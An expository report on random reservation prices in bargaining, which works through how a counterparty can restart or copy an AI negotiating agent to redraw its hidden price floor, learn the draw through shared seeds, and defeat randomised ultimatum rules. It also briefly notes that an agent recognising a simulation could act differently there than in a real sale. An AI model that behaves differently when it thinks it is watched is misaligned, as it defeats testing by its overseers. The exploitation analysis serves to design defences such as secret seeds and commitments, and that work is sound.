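# Random reservation prices when an exploiter can redraw them, and ways to fix one draw per real transaction

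## Reservation prices, random thresholds and copies that can be queried

A reservation price is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. Negotiators keep it secret because a counterparty who knows it has little reason to offer anything better. Sometimes they cannot, for instance when anyone can work out what the goods are worth to their owner. A party in that position can pick its reservation price at random from a range, so that even a well-informed counterparty has to guess.

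The idea that randomness conceals goes back to the founding work of game theory in the 1940s. Applied to a price limit, it assumes that the counterparty gets one guess. This is usually a safe assumption about people but much less safe about software, because a buyer may be able to restart a software agent, or turn to another copy of it, and keep asking until a generous limit comes up. Exactly what the buyer gets from those copies determines how much protection a random limit gives and what it takes to hold an agent to one random limit per real deal.

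### One sale, with and without a hat

Suppose Ana is selling a used bicycle. She would rather keep it than sell it for less than $200, so $200 is her reservation price. Ben would pay up to $300, so $300 is his reservation price. Any price between the two leaves both of them better off than no sale, and the $100 difference is the gain from trade. Haggling determines how they split it.

If Ben knows Ana's floor is $200, he can offer exactly that and refuse to move. The offer is just good enough for Ana to prefer selling the bicycle to keeping it, so she accepts and Ben gets the whole gain from the trade. This works only if Ben can commit to his offer, and Ana could do the same to him if she knew his ceiling and could make a final demand. Anyone who can commit to a final offer can take advantage of a limit that is both fixed and known.

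Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built the same behaviour into a benchmark for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf. The counterparty follows a script in which, if the agent discloses its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and holds to it. Liu ran a simple rule-based agent with and without one extra sentence that stated the limit. With the sentence, every agreement the agent reached was exactly at the limit. That outcome follows from the script, which Liu calls deliberately harsher than today's language-model counterparties, since they often fail to exploit a limit they know. The benchmark therefore measures what a competent opponent could take from a known limit, rather than what current opponents do take.

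Ana could instead choose her limit at random. Before she meets Ben, she puts six slips of paper in a hat, marked from $200 to $250 in steps of $10, and pulls one out without showing him. She will sell only at the price on the slip or higher. Her limit is now a *random reservation price*, and the number on the slip is one *draw* from it. Game theorists would call her method a mixed strategy. A pure strategy is one definite plan, such as "sell at $220 or more". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes how a player can build further strategies from pure ones by choosing a randomising device, such as a die or a coin, and deciding in advance which plan goes with each result. The mixed strategy is the resulting set of probabilities over plans.

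Even if Ben knows everything about the hat, he doesn't know which slip was drawn. An offer of $200 succeeds only if the $200 slip was drawn, and a higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves him less. So he now has a reason to offer more than Ana's true minimum. But Ana loses some sales. If the slip is for $240 and Ben stops at $220, both end up with less than they could have had.

Ana also has to abide by the slip, which is hard because once Ben has made his final offer of $220, accepting it would leave her $20 ahead even if the price on the slip is higher. If she gives in at that point, her real floor is $200, and if Ben expects her to give in, he will offer accordingly. Software can keep to a drawn price more reliably than Ana because its owner can program it to refuse lower offers and leave it no discretion.

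The abstract of *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with this view of mixing as concealment. The paper's model adds a player who worries that the opponent will "find out" his mixed strategy. An opponent who does so learns the probabilities, which correspond to the contents of the hat, but not which slip is in Ana's pocket.

### What is different about a software agent

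Ben could come back the next day and try $200 again, but Ana would recognise him and would still have the slip in her pocket. Suppose instead that Ana hands the sale to an AI agent, a program that reads Ben's messages and answers for her.

An AI agent's behaviour comes from code, which can be run more than once. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that this makes AI agents predictable in certain cases, because an outsider can inspect the source code and reason about it, or run a copy in a simulated environment. They assume that either method takes effort and so lowers the outsider's payoff. For an agent built on a large language model, running a copy is probably more practical, because nobody can simply read the agent's behaviour from its code.

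Then there is memory. Many agents have none of their own from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default. The developer's program sends the entire conversation so far with every request, and the model answers on the strength of that. The program can also write the model's side of the earlier conversation itself. (There is an exception in beta: with message threads the service can keep the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.)

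In such a design, the agent remembers only what the sender includes in the request. If Ana's server assembles the requests, it can store Ben's past offers and the slip and include them each time. But if the server files these records by session and Ben can start a new session, the agent will have no record of him and will draw another slip. If the copy runs on Ben's computer, Ben decides what it remembers.

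*Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that an agent which credibly forgets past offers cannot sustain threats that rest on reputation, and that bargaining may become more efficient as a result. It cautions that such forgetting is hard to make credible, because a program could keep hidden copies of what it claims to have deleted. For a seller with a random floor, the danger is that an agent which has forgotten refusing Ben has usually forgotten the slip too, so Ben may get a new draw. The agent doesn't need to remember Ben or his offers, as long as it comes back to the same slip.

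Whether two copies draw the same number depends on where their randomness comes from. Programs commonly compute "random" numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so two copies with the same seed and the same inputs will draw the same number. Copies with different seeds, or with a physical source of randomness, will draw independently. The source of randomness therefore determines much of what Ben can learn about the real sale from a copy.

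### Offline copies and restartable live sessions

An *exploiter* is a counterparty who uses copies or restarts to get better terms. Ben can become one in two ways, which are easy to confuse because in both he asks the same program the same question many times.

In one, Ben has obtained the agent's program and runs a copy at home. He offers the copy $200, then $210, and at $230 it accepts. This acceptance binds neither Ana nor Ben. He has learned how the copy responds, but he must still deal with the real agent to buy the bicycle. This is an *offline copy*. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) uses a similar arrangement, in which a customer pays a programmer to run an AI assistant in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) before she trusts it with her savings. The paper assumes that the AI either does not learn that it is in a simulation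 or cannot react to the fact. Without this assumption, an agent that recognized the simulation could refuse offers there that it would accept in a real sale, and Ben's observations would be of little use.

In the other case, Ben opens a session with Ana's actual agent and offers $200. The agent refuses. He opens a new session and repeats the offer, and a fresh instance with no record of him draws a new slip. Eventually an instance draws the $200 slip and accepts. This is a *restartable live session*, and each new slip is a *redraw*. Because $200 is the lowest offer that could succeed, Ben gets the best possible price when the agent accepts. With each refusal he loses a little time, perhaps pays a fee, and risks another buyer getting there first. When these losses are small, drawing the price at random leaves Ana no better off than she was with a known floor of $200.

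An acceptance in the shop counts because the law lets software make contracts. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the state's rule on automated transactions, provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the agents did. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, as in Ben's case. The UN Information Service (2024) reported the adoption of a Model Law on Automated Contracting, meant for use with AI and in machine-to-machine transactions. The model law, drafted by UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, includes an article on the legal recognition of contracts formed by automated systems.

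These provisions deal with the absence of a human reviewer, not with whether Ana could escape a sale that Ben reached on his fortieth restart. Under the model law, interpreters are to have regard to good faith, so Ana's lawyer would have some basis for an argument. But a seller who has to sue to recover her floor price has already lost most of the protection the hat was meant to provide.

A rehearsal can be hard to tell apart from a real sale. If the agent issues written quotations that stay valid for a day, Ben can collect ten of them from ten sessions and accept the cheapest. Ana is bound by all ten in the meantime, even though Ben has agreed to nothing. Or if the program Ben runs at home contains the key with which Ana's agent signs its acceptances, a rehearsal on his own computer may produce a document that looks exactly like a real sale. The difference is whether an acceptance can bind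 Ana, and the location of the computer is only a rough guide to that. In this report, a *live transaction* is an interaction whose outcome binds the agent's owner and moves money or goods.

### What the exploiter can gain

Copies can give Ben three different things, and people tend to reason badly about whether a random floor is "safe" when they treat these as one.

Ben may learn the *distribution*, meaning which slips are in the hat and how many of each. Offline copies that draw independently are enough for this, since he can run the program repeatedly and tally the lowest offer it accepts each time. He can then work out the best single offer to make. Ana can tolerate this, within limits, because she can choose the slips assuming that he will learn what they are. A random floor that worked only while its probabilities stayed secret would be little better than a secret fixed floor.

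Ben may learn the *particular draw*, the number on the slip used in the live transaction. Independent copies can't give him this, however many he has. He needs a copy that shares the real agent's seed and inputs, or some other glimpse of the number itself. With such a *leaked draw*, Ben offers exactly the price on the slip, and Ana loses whatever he would have added to be safe. He still can't change the slip, so if the price on it is $240, the bicycle will cost him $240.

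Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference between these two kinds of knowledge with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by picking each move with equal probability. An opponent gains nothing from knowing the probabilities but can win every time by learning the robot's next move in advance.

In the same game, an opponent who knows neither the probabilities nor the robot's next move can still win if he may cancel and replay any round he fails to win. He can play rock every time, and the robot will eventually play scissors. A live session that Ben can restart gives him the same advantage, a *choice among draws*. Because it requires no information, hiding things from Ben doesn't take it away. Even if Ana sealed the hat and burned each slip after use, he could keep knocking until a draw favored him.

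The gains reinforce one another. If Ben knows the distribution, he knows that no slip is below $200 and doesn't waste time waiting for one. If restarting takes time or money, he can also judge whether to try again or settle for $210. But a seller who wants to stop him has to know which gain she is trying to deny him, because different defences block different gains.

A secret seed and a commitment are both meant to stop an exploiter from choosing among draws, while keeping the particular draw hidden. With a secret seed, the agent computes the same draw however often someone restarts the same transaction. A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden draw before any offer arrives. A verifiable random function lets the seller prove that a draw was the only correct one for that transaction, and is meant to stop anyone, including the seller, from choosing among draws. A protected key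 is meant to stop an exploiter from learning the particular draw, since a copy of the agent without the key cannot compute it.

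## A seller with a random price floor

Ana is selling a desk next. She won't take less than $50, and Ben will pay up to $100, so there is $50 of gain to divide. Both of them know both limits. Ana's agent draws a price floor at random, with every price from $50 to $100 equally likely, and accepts any offer at or above it. Ben makes the offers, knows how the agent draws its floor, and cares only about his average profit.

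On a single draw, the seller accepts an offer of p dollars with probability F(p) = (p − 50)/50. An offer of $60 succeeds one time in five, and an offer of $90 four times in five.

### One draw, hidden or leaked

If Ben can make only one offer, p, against a hidden floor, his average profit is the profit on a sale times the chance of a sale, (100 − p)(p − 50)/50. This is largest at $75, halfway between the two values. That offer succeeds half the time and gives each of them $25 when it does, so each gains $12.50 on average. If Ben had known the floor was $50, Ana would have gained nothing. But the protection is wasteful, because half the time there is no sale and they lose the $50 they could have gained between them.

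If the draw leaks, Ben offers exactly the floor and always gets the desk. The floor averages $75, so Ana and Ben each gain $25 on average, which is twice what Ana gains without the leak. She loses from the leak when the floor is below $75, because Ben pays $62.50 on average instead of $75. But when the floor is above $75, the desk sells for $87.50 on average, and without the leak it wouldn't sell at all.

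A leak can also hurt Ana. In the bicycle sale, her six slips ran from $200 to $250, and Ben would have paid $300. If the slip is hidden, his two best offers are $240 and $250, which are equally good for him and leave Ana an average of about $33 and $50 above her true minimum, respectively. If he sees the slip, she averages $25. Secrecy helps her here because Ben values the bicycle so far above the top slip that he will offer an amount at or near it to make a sale likely. In the desk sale, secrecy hurts her. In both sales, a single fixed draw earns her $25 on average even when Ben knows what it is.

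### Free redraws

Next, let Ben restart the live agent, with each floor hidden and independent of the others. Let k be the number of draws he gets, counting the first, and suppose that he makes the same offer each time. All k draws refuse with probability (1 − F(p))^k, so the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − F(p))^k.

To find his best offer, write q for the chance that a single draw refuses, which is (100 − p)/50. His profit on a sale is then 50q and his average profit is 50q(1 − q^k). Setting the derivative to zero gives q^k = 1/(k + 1), and so

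p = 100 − 50(k + 1)^(−1/k).

With k = 1 this is the $75 from before. With ten draws the best offer is about $60.66, and with a hundred it is about $52.26. The chance of a sale at the best offer is k/(k + 1), so Ben's lower offers also succeed more often. With ten draws, his best offer succeeds ten times in eleven. As k grows, the price falls towards $50 and a sale becomes almost certain.

A few redraws help Ana. With two draws, Ben's best repeated offer is $71.13 and it succeeds two times in three, which gives her $14.09 on average instead of $12.50. Some sales that a high first draw would have prevented now go through on the second, and at this stage this matters more to her than the lower price. With five draws her average falls to $12.55, and with six it is $11.87, which is less than she gets with one. With two draws, Ben does slightly better by offering $68.75 and then $75 than by repeating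 $71.13, but the pattern is similar.

Ben does better still if he can both see the draws and choose among them, as with the written quotations that stay valid for a day. If he gets a quote of the floor from each of ten sessions and takes the lowest, he pays $54.55 on average. With k sessions, he pays an average of 50 + 50/(k + 1), the expected value of the lowest of k uniform draws. Letting Ben see the floor helps Ana when there is one draw but hurts her when there are ten.

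### When each redraw costs something

Restarts are rarely quite free. Suppose that each draw costs Ben c dollars, in fees or in the value of his time, and that he can go on for as long as he likes. If he always offers p, he needs 1/F(p) draws on average, so the desk costs him p + c/F(p) in all. Written in terms of x = p − 50, the amount he offers above Ana's true value, the total is 50 + x + 50c/x. The smallest total comes at x = √(50c), and his best offer is therefore

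p = 50 + √(50c).

(Making the first draw free would lower his bill by c but leave the best offer unchanged.)

At $2 a draw he offers $60, needs five draws on average and spends $10 on them. At one cent a draw he offers about $50.71 and needs about 71 draws. Ana's gain is proportional to the square root of the cost per draw, so a restart that is a hundred times cheaper cuts her gain only by a factor of ten. But an automated request to a software agent can cost much less than a cent, which would reduce her gain further.

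| What Ben faces | Price he pays | Chance of a sale | Ana's average gain | Ben's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known floor of $50 | $50 | certain | $0 | $50 |
| One hidden draw | $75 | 50% | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| One leaked draw | $75 on average | certain | $25 | $25 |
| 10 free hidden draws | $60.66 | 91% | $9.69 | $35.76 |
| 100 free hidden draws | $52.26 | 99% | $2.23 | $47.27 |
| The lowest of 10 leaked draws | $54.55 on average | certain | $4.55 | $45.45 |
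| Unlimited hidden draws at $2 each | $60 | certain | $10 | $30 after costs |
| Unlimited hidden draws at 1 cent each | $50.71 | certain | $0.71 | $48.59 after costs |

Restarts hurt Ana only when they are cheap. At $8 a draw, Ben's best offer is $70 and he keeps restarting until it succeeds, so Ana gains $20 for certain, which is more than she would get if he could not restart. This holds for any cost per draw between $3.13 and $12.50. Above $12.50, another try costs Ben more than it is worth to him, so he stops after the first.

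### Why randomise at all?

Ana could have set a fixed floor of $99 from the start and done better. If she can program the agent to turn down $75 because the random floor came out at $80, she can also program it to turn down everything below $99. Ben would pay $100, so he buys at $99 and Ana gains $49. Restarting the agent doesn't help him, because the floor is $99 every time.

That plan requires Ana to know what Ben himself would pay. She can manage without knowing this if she knows how values are spread among her buyers, which economists call knowing the demand. Suppose buyers' values are equally likely to lie anywhere from $50 to $100. A fixed price of $75 sells to half of them and earns her an average of $12.50 per buyer. With the random floor, each buyer offers the price halfway between $50 and his own value, many of these offers fall below the floor, and she earns an average of only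 $4.17 per buyer.

This holds beyond the desk. In *Optimal Selling Strategies*, Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) considered a seller who meets buyers one at a time and can commit to any selling procedure, as long as she tells the buyers what it is. She might lower her price in random steps, or invite bids and accept each with an announced probability, which is equivalent to setting a random floor. They showed that no such procedure beats a single take-it-or-leave-it price if everyone cares only about averages.

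Under any selling procedure, a buyer who values the item at v has some overall chance H(v) of getting it. This chance cannot fall as v rises, because buyers act in their own interest and those who value the item more will accept worse terms to get it. The seller's average profit is a weighted sum of these chances, with positive weights at some values and negative weights at others. She wants H to be as high as possible where the weight is positive and as low as possible where it is negative. Since H cannot fall, she does best when it jumps once from zero to one, at some value v*. A fixed price of v* achieves this, because buyers above v* always get the item and those below never do.

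They explain that haggling encourages buyers to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one. Ben's restarts are an extreme case of this.

*Pricing Randomized Allocations* (Briest, Chawla and colleagues, 2009) gives a shorter proof of a closely related result, Theorem 3.2. In its setting, the seller offers a menu of lotteries, each of which gives the buyer a stated chance of the item for a stated price. Ana's random floor amounts to such a menu. An offer of $75 gets Ben the desk half the time, and he pays only if he gets it, so he pays an average of $37.50 for a 50% chance of the desk.

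The proof turns any menu for a single item into a random posted price that earns the same on average. For example, a menu might offer a half chance of getting the item for $30 and a certain sale for $75. The first half of the chance costs $30, a rate of $60 for the whole item, and the second half costs another $45, a rate of $90. The seller can replace this menu with a coin toss between posted prices of $60 and $90. A buyer who values the item at $100 would choose the certain sale from the menu and pay $75. With the coin toss, he buys at either price and pays $75 on average. A buyer who values the item at $70 would choose the half chance and pay $30. With the coin toss, he buys only when the price is $60, which is half the time, so he again pays $30 on average. The coin toss therefore earns the same as the menu from each buyer. Its earnings are the average of what $60 and $90 would each earn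 as a fixed price, so the better of those two fixed prices earns at least as much as the menu.

The same conversion shows how Ana lost money on the desk. With her hidden floor, she earns what she would earn by refusing to sell half the time and otherwise posting a price drawn uniformly from $50 to $100.

Riley and Zeckhauser assumed that buyers do not mind risk. With risk-averse buyers, a fixed price is no longer best. The seller can instead invite a bid and make acceptance more likely the higher the bid is. A very cautious buyer will then bid close to his full value, because he might lose the item by bidding lower. Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2001) likewise found in *When to Haggle* that the seller can gain by making an offer and, if a risk-averse buyer refuses it, making a second one only with some probability. These schemes work because the buyer fears that a refusal will be final,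 so they do not work on a buyer who can restart the seller for free.

A seller can also use a random floor to find out what a buyer would have paid. Riley and Zeckhauser suggest that once a buyer has refused the fixed price, the seller should ask him for a bid and promise to accept it with a probability proportional to its size. The buyer's best bid is then half his value, so the seller can double the bid to learn the value. She can make the probabilities so small that she hardly ever sells at these low prices. They regard this as mostly "a theoretical nicety", and restarts would defeat the method. If a low bid succeeds one time in a thousand, a program can submit it several thousand times and will probably get the low price.

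Their result also doesn't rule out some uses of randomness. Random refusals can deter unfair offers when the responder cannot set her own price, and a seller with several different items can sometimes profit from selling chances at them. But a seller who can commit and knows the demand for her one desk has no reason to draw her floor at random.

### When the seller does not know the demand

The best fixed price depends on demand, and a seller with a new or unusual product may know little about it. She can hedge by choosing her price at random. Chawla, Malec and Sivan (2010) make the same distinction in *The power of randomness in Bayesian optimal mechanism design*. Randomness doesn't help a seller of one item who knows the distribution of values, but it protects her against the worst case when she doesn't know it.

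*Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (2019) has a small example of how the hedge works. A seller with no costs knows that either every buyer values the item at $1, or half the buyers value it at $2 and the rest at nothing. A fixed price can guarantee her at most 50 cents per buyer, because any price above $1 earns nothing in the first case and a price of $1 earns 50 cents in the second. If she instead charges $1 with probability two thirds and $2 with probability one third, she earns an average of two thirds of a dollar per buyer in either case. In the first case, only the $1 price earns anything. In the second, the $1 price earns 50 cents per buyer and the $2 price earns a dollar.

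If buyers can redraw the price for free, they all wait for $1, and the seller's guarantee falls back to 50 cents. She loses the hedge but is no worse off than with the best fixed price.

However, she can be worse off. Bergemann and Schlag (2008) give the standard treatment of a seller who knows only the range of possible values. Caldentey, Liu and Lobel (2016), in *Intertemporal Pricing Under Minimax Regret*, credit them with the first use of minimax regret for this problem. Regret is the difference between what the seller could have earned if she had known the buyer's value and what she earned. A minimax-regret price minimizes the largest possible regret.

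A seller has no costs and faces a buyer whose value lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If she fixes a price of p, her regret is the money she misses out on, which is nearly p when the buyer's value is just below p and he doesn't buy, and 1 − p when his value is 1 and she undercharges him. A price of 1/2 balances these two cases, so her worst regret is 1/2.

Bergemann and Schlag's solution is to draw the price from the range between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1, with density 1/p, so lower prices are somewhat more likely. Hartline (2026) restates and proves this solution in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*. A buyer with a value v in that range buys whenever the price is at or below v. The seller's average revenue from him is each such price times its density, added up from 1/e to v. Since p times 1/p is 1, the sum is v − 1/e, and her regret is 1/e whatever v is. A buyer with a value below 1/e never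 buys, but the seller then misses less than 1/e. Her worst regret is therefore about 0.37, compared with 0.50 for the best fixed price.

No pricing rule can do better. In Hartline's proof, an opponent picks the buyer's value at random so that every price from 1/e to 1 earns the same average revenue, 1/e, and lower prices earn less. The buyer's value averages 2/e, so the seller misses out on at least 1/e on average, whatever she charges.

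Unlike Ana's floor, this is a posted price, so the buyer sees it before he decides. The guarantee already allows for that, but it holds only if he gets a single draw. With free redraws, every buyer who values the item above 1/e waits until the price comes out at or just above 1/e. A buyer with a value of 1 then pays 1/e, and the seller's regret is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. That is worse than the 0.50 she would have had with a fixed price of 1/2.

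Suppose Ana knows only that no buyer values her desk above $100. The calculation then applies to the part of the price above her $50. Her best fixed price is $75, with a worst regret of $25. The random price runs from $68.39 to $100 and cuts the worst regret to $18.39. Free redraws raise the worst regret to $31.61.

Redraws do more harm here than in the two-price example. Free redraws turn any random price into a fixed price at the bottom of its range, and in the example with $1 and $2, that bottom price happened to be the best fixed price. Bergemann and Schlag's bottom price is well below the best fixed price. The seller counts on higher draws to make up for it, and redraws eliminate them.

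The outcome also depends on what the seller wants to guarantee. Hartline prefers a guarantee in proportion to what the seller could have earned. A seller with no costs who knows that buyers' values lie between $10 and $100 can secure about 30% of the buyer's value by charging $10 with probability 0.30 and otherwise drawing a higher price at random. If buyers can redraw, they all pay $10, and the guarantee falls to 10%. No fixed price can guarantee more than 10% either, because any price above $10 earns nothing from a buyer whose value is $10.

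*Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2023) extends Bergemann and Schlag's one-buyer problem to auctions with several bidders. When the seller knows little about the range of values, her best rule is a second-price auction with a random reserve. The highest bidder wins only if their bid meets the reserve, and pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is higher. When she knows the range fairly precisely, a different kind of auction does better. A bidder who could get the auction rerun until the reserve came out low would undermine the random reserve just as Ben undermines Ana's floor.

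The gains from hedging may be large in practice. Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, studied firms that price several products when demand is uncertain. They identified conditions in which a random price is no better than a fixed one, but on problems built from grocery scanner data, randomising raised worst-case revenue by up to 92%. They suggest that a chain could randomise by charging different prices in different regions or weeks. Customers could then easily see the draws, and some could easily choose among them by putting off a purchase for a few weeks or shopping across a nearby regional border, much as if they could redraw the price.

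### When a random floor is exactly worthless

If free redraws reduce a random floor to the bottom of its range, and the bottom is the seller's true value, she gains nothing from the sale. With a range from $70 to $100, Ana would still gain $20, but a fixed floor of $70 would give her the same gain, so the randomness adds nothing. This is exactly true only if redraws are free and unlimited, an acceptance binds the seller, and the exploiter knows the distribution.

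To count as free, redraws must take no time as well as no money. With a continuous range of floors, Ben can get the desk for as close to $50 as he likes, though never for exactly $50. But an offer of $50.01 succeeds only about once in 5,000 draws. If there is a 1% chance after each refusal that someone else buys the desk, waiting that long is too risky, and his best offer rises to $54.55.

*Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) works out how impatience affects shoppers in a similar position. In each period a shop posts either its usual price p or, with probability q, a price that is lower by ε. A buyer who arrives at the usual price can wait for the discount, but values a benefit in the next period at a fraction γ of the same benefit now. Buyers who value the item at between p and p + qεγ/(1 − γ) wait, although they would have bought at once if the price never changed.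 Suppose the usual price is $80 and there is a 10% chance of a $10 discount in each period. If γ is 0.95, buyers with values up to $99 wait. If γ is 0.99, buyers with values up to $179 wait. As γ approaches 1, everybody waits and the shop sells only at the discounted price.

Caldentey and colleagues found a similar loss for a seller who knows only the range of customers' values and changes her price over a season on a non-random schedule. Her worst-case regret is always higher when customers time their purchases than when they buy as soon as the price suits them. If she doesn't know which kind of customers she has, she should price as if they all time their purchases. The equivalent advice to Ana would be to assume Ben can restart the agent unless she has made sure he can't.

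The acceptance has to bind Ana, because if an offline copy accepts $50.01, Ben still offers the real agent $75. He also offers $75 if Ana can detect a string of restarts and cancel any sale that follows it.

Ben also needs to know the lowest possible floor. If it is $50 but he thinks it is $40, he may keep offering $45 forever. If he thinks it is $60, he will pay $60. Ana shouldn't rely on Ben not knowing the minimum. After a thousand trial runs on an offline copy, the lowest floor he has found will be on average about five cents above the true minimum, plus any error from the step size of his offers.

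## Random refusal of unfair splits in the ultimatum game

Ana's best plan for the desk was a fixed floor of $99, which works because Ben would rather gain $1 than nothing. But if Ben also had an agent, with orders never to pay more than $51, there would be no sale. If both sides can hold out, each needs some idea of a fair price and a way to respond when the other demands more. One suggestion is to refuse unfair terms at random, just often enough that the proposer would do no better than by offering fair ones.

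The usual setting for this idea is the ultimatum game. Ben and Ana play once. Ben proposes how to divide $10 between them, and Ana can only accept or refuse. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares this to a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of the $3,000 gain.

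If Ana cares only about money, she will accept an offer of $1, and Ben, who can predict this, will offer no more. In practice, people often reject low offers. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and only 20% of $1 offers. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

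### The rule and its origin

Suppose Ana thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts every lower offer, Ben will make a very low one. If she refuses them all, he does best to offer $5, but if he honestly believes her fair share is only a cent less and offers $4.99, they both get nothing.

Yudkowsky's rule lies between the two. Ana accepts any offer of $5 or more. If Ben proposes to keep x dollars, with x above 5, she accepts with a probability just under 5/x. If he proposes to keep $6, she accepts slightly less than five times in six, so he averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to propose an even split. Ana averages about $3.33, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused. Yudkowsky suggests raising 5/x to the power 1.01, which makes Ben's average fall slowly as he tries to keep more.

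The idea began without probabilities in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), a forum post that followed a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post considers two programs that score 12 points each if they cooperate and 8 each if they fail to agree. One accepts only a deal that gives it 14 points and the other 9. Yudkowsky advises the other to refuse, because programs that can read its code would otherwise offer it nothing better. But it can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 points and its opponent 11, since the opponent would have got 12 by being fair.

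A reader's comment under the post added the randomness. If the opponent insists on 13 points to your 11, you accept with probability 80%. The opponent then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as under the fair deal. The 2016 page has the full rule, which lowers the acceptance probability a little further so that unfair demands are slightly unprofitable. Yudkowsky had suggested it "in private discussion", in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. The page gives no formal derivation and notes that economists may already have published something similar. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a later forum post, quotes a version from Yudkowsky's fiction, adapted to a $10 pot and an acceptance probability of 5/6.

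### What restarts do to it

Ana's agent can carry out the rule by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepting if u is below 5/x. From here on, the arithmetic leaves out the "just under". Ana again has a random reservation price, which is a floor on her share of the $10. Half the time, u is below one half, so the floor is zero and Ben can keep everything.

Now let Ben restart the agent after a refusal, with a new u each time. If he has two tries and asks for $6 in both, they both fail one time in 36, and he averages 6 × 35/36, or about $5.83. He can do better by asking for more. With k tries at the same demand he averages

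x[1 − (1 − 5/x)^k].

If a single try fails with probability r = 1 − 5/x, his average earnings from k tries are 5(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)). With one try, this is just the first term, so every demand earns him $5 on average. With two or more, his average rises with r, so his best demand is the one Ana is most likely to refuse.

| Ben asks to keep | Accepted per try | Average, 1 try | Average, 2 tries | Average, 10 tries |
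|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $5.83 | $6.00 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $6.88 | $8.00 |
| $10 | 50% | $5.00 | $7.50 | $9.99 |

With unlimited free tries, Ben keeps all $10, and he needs only two tries on average. The desk was much better protected, since an offer one cent above Ana's minimum succeeded about once in 5,000 draws. The ultimatum rule fails faster because its leniency gives even a demand for the full $10 a good chance. Restart fees don't help much. After a refusal, Ben can always restart and propose an even split, so another try is worth at least $5 to him and he will pay any fee below that.

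Ana could make each copy stricter. Suppose she knows that Ben has exactly k tries, and let a be the probability that a copy accepts when he asks for $6. At least one copy accepts with probability 1 − (1 − a)^k. To hold his average to $5, this can be at most 5/6, which gives

a = 1 − (1/6)^(1/k).

The acceptance probability *a* is the original 5/6 for one try, about 0.59 for two, 0.16 for ten and 0.018 for a hundred. For large *k* it is close to 1.79/*k*, so it goes to zero and the rule becomes flat refusal. Long before that, the rule is harsh on proposers who don't restart. If *a* is set for ten tries, a proposer who sincerely thinks $6 is fair and asks once will be refused 84% of the time.

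Even this is too lenient, because it assumes that Ben keeps making the same demand. He could save his last try for an even split, which Ana always accepts. With two tries, he then averages 6a + 5(1 − a), or 5 + a dollars, which is more than $5 for any a above zero. With ten tries and a at 0.16, he can ask for $6 up to nine times before backing down, and he averages about $5.80. If Ben can both restart and back down, Ana has to refuse every unfair split to deter him, even if he has only two tries.

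Flat refusal does survive restarts, but it brings back the loss of the whole $10 over a one-cent disagreement.

Yudkowsky warned of much the same problem in his 2013 post. An agent that penalises an unfair price by selling fewer paperclips has to consider the buyer's other opportunities, because the penalty achieves nothing if the buyer can "go next door, get the same offer again" and make up the quantity there. Nothing in that example is random, so a better way of drawing random numbers wouldn't fix it. The penalty works only if the buyer's total outcome, after visiting everyone who will deal with him, is worse than the fair one.

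### When the draw leaks

Suppose Ben can't restart, and Ana's agent draws one u that applies to whatever split he proposes. If he learns u in advance, he keeps all $10 when it is below one half and 5/u dollars otherwise. The first case adds 10 × 1/2 = $5 to his average. The second adds the integral of 5/u from 1/2 to 1, which is 5 ln 2, or about $3.47. So he keeps about $8.47 on average and leaves Ana $1.53, although he would have offered her $5 if the draw had stayed hidden. In the desk sale, a leak helped Ana because it allowed sales that the hidden floor would have prevented. Here, a hidden draw prevents no deals as long as Ben responds to it by offering $5.

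He doesn't need a leak if the agent lets him make repeated offers against the same u. He can start by asking for everything and lower his demand one cent at a time until the agent accepts.

A separate draw for each possible split would make a leak worse. Ben could look through all the splits, cent by cent, and would almost always find an acceptable one that left Ana a few cents at most.

### Objections without restarts

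Even when Ben gets one try and knows nothing about the draw, the rule can waste money. If he really won't settle for less than $6, one deal in six fails, and the two of them together lose an average of $1.67 per deal. The defence is that both simple alternatives are worse, since always refusing would lose the whole $10 and always accepting would teach Ben to ask for more.

Human responders refuse unfair offers more often than the rule requires. In the results that Yudkowsky cites, a proposer who asks for $7 averages $3.15, compared with just under $5 under the rule. Responders may need to be stricter than the rule to make up for others who are more lenient. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 70% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, but a few "doves" accept it 90% of the time, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, and the proposer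 can't tell which ones are, he earns more on average by offering $3 than by offering $5.

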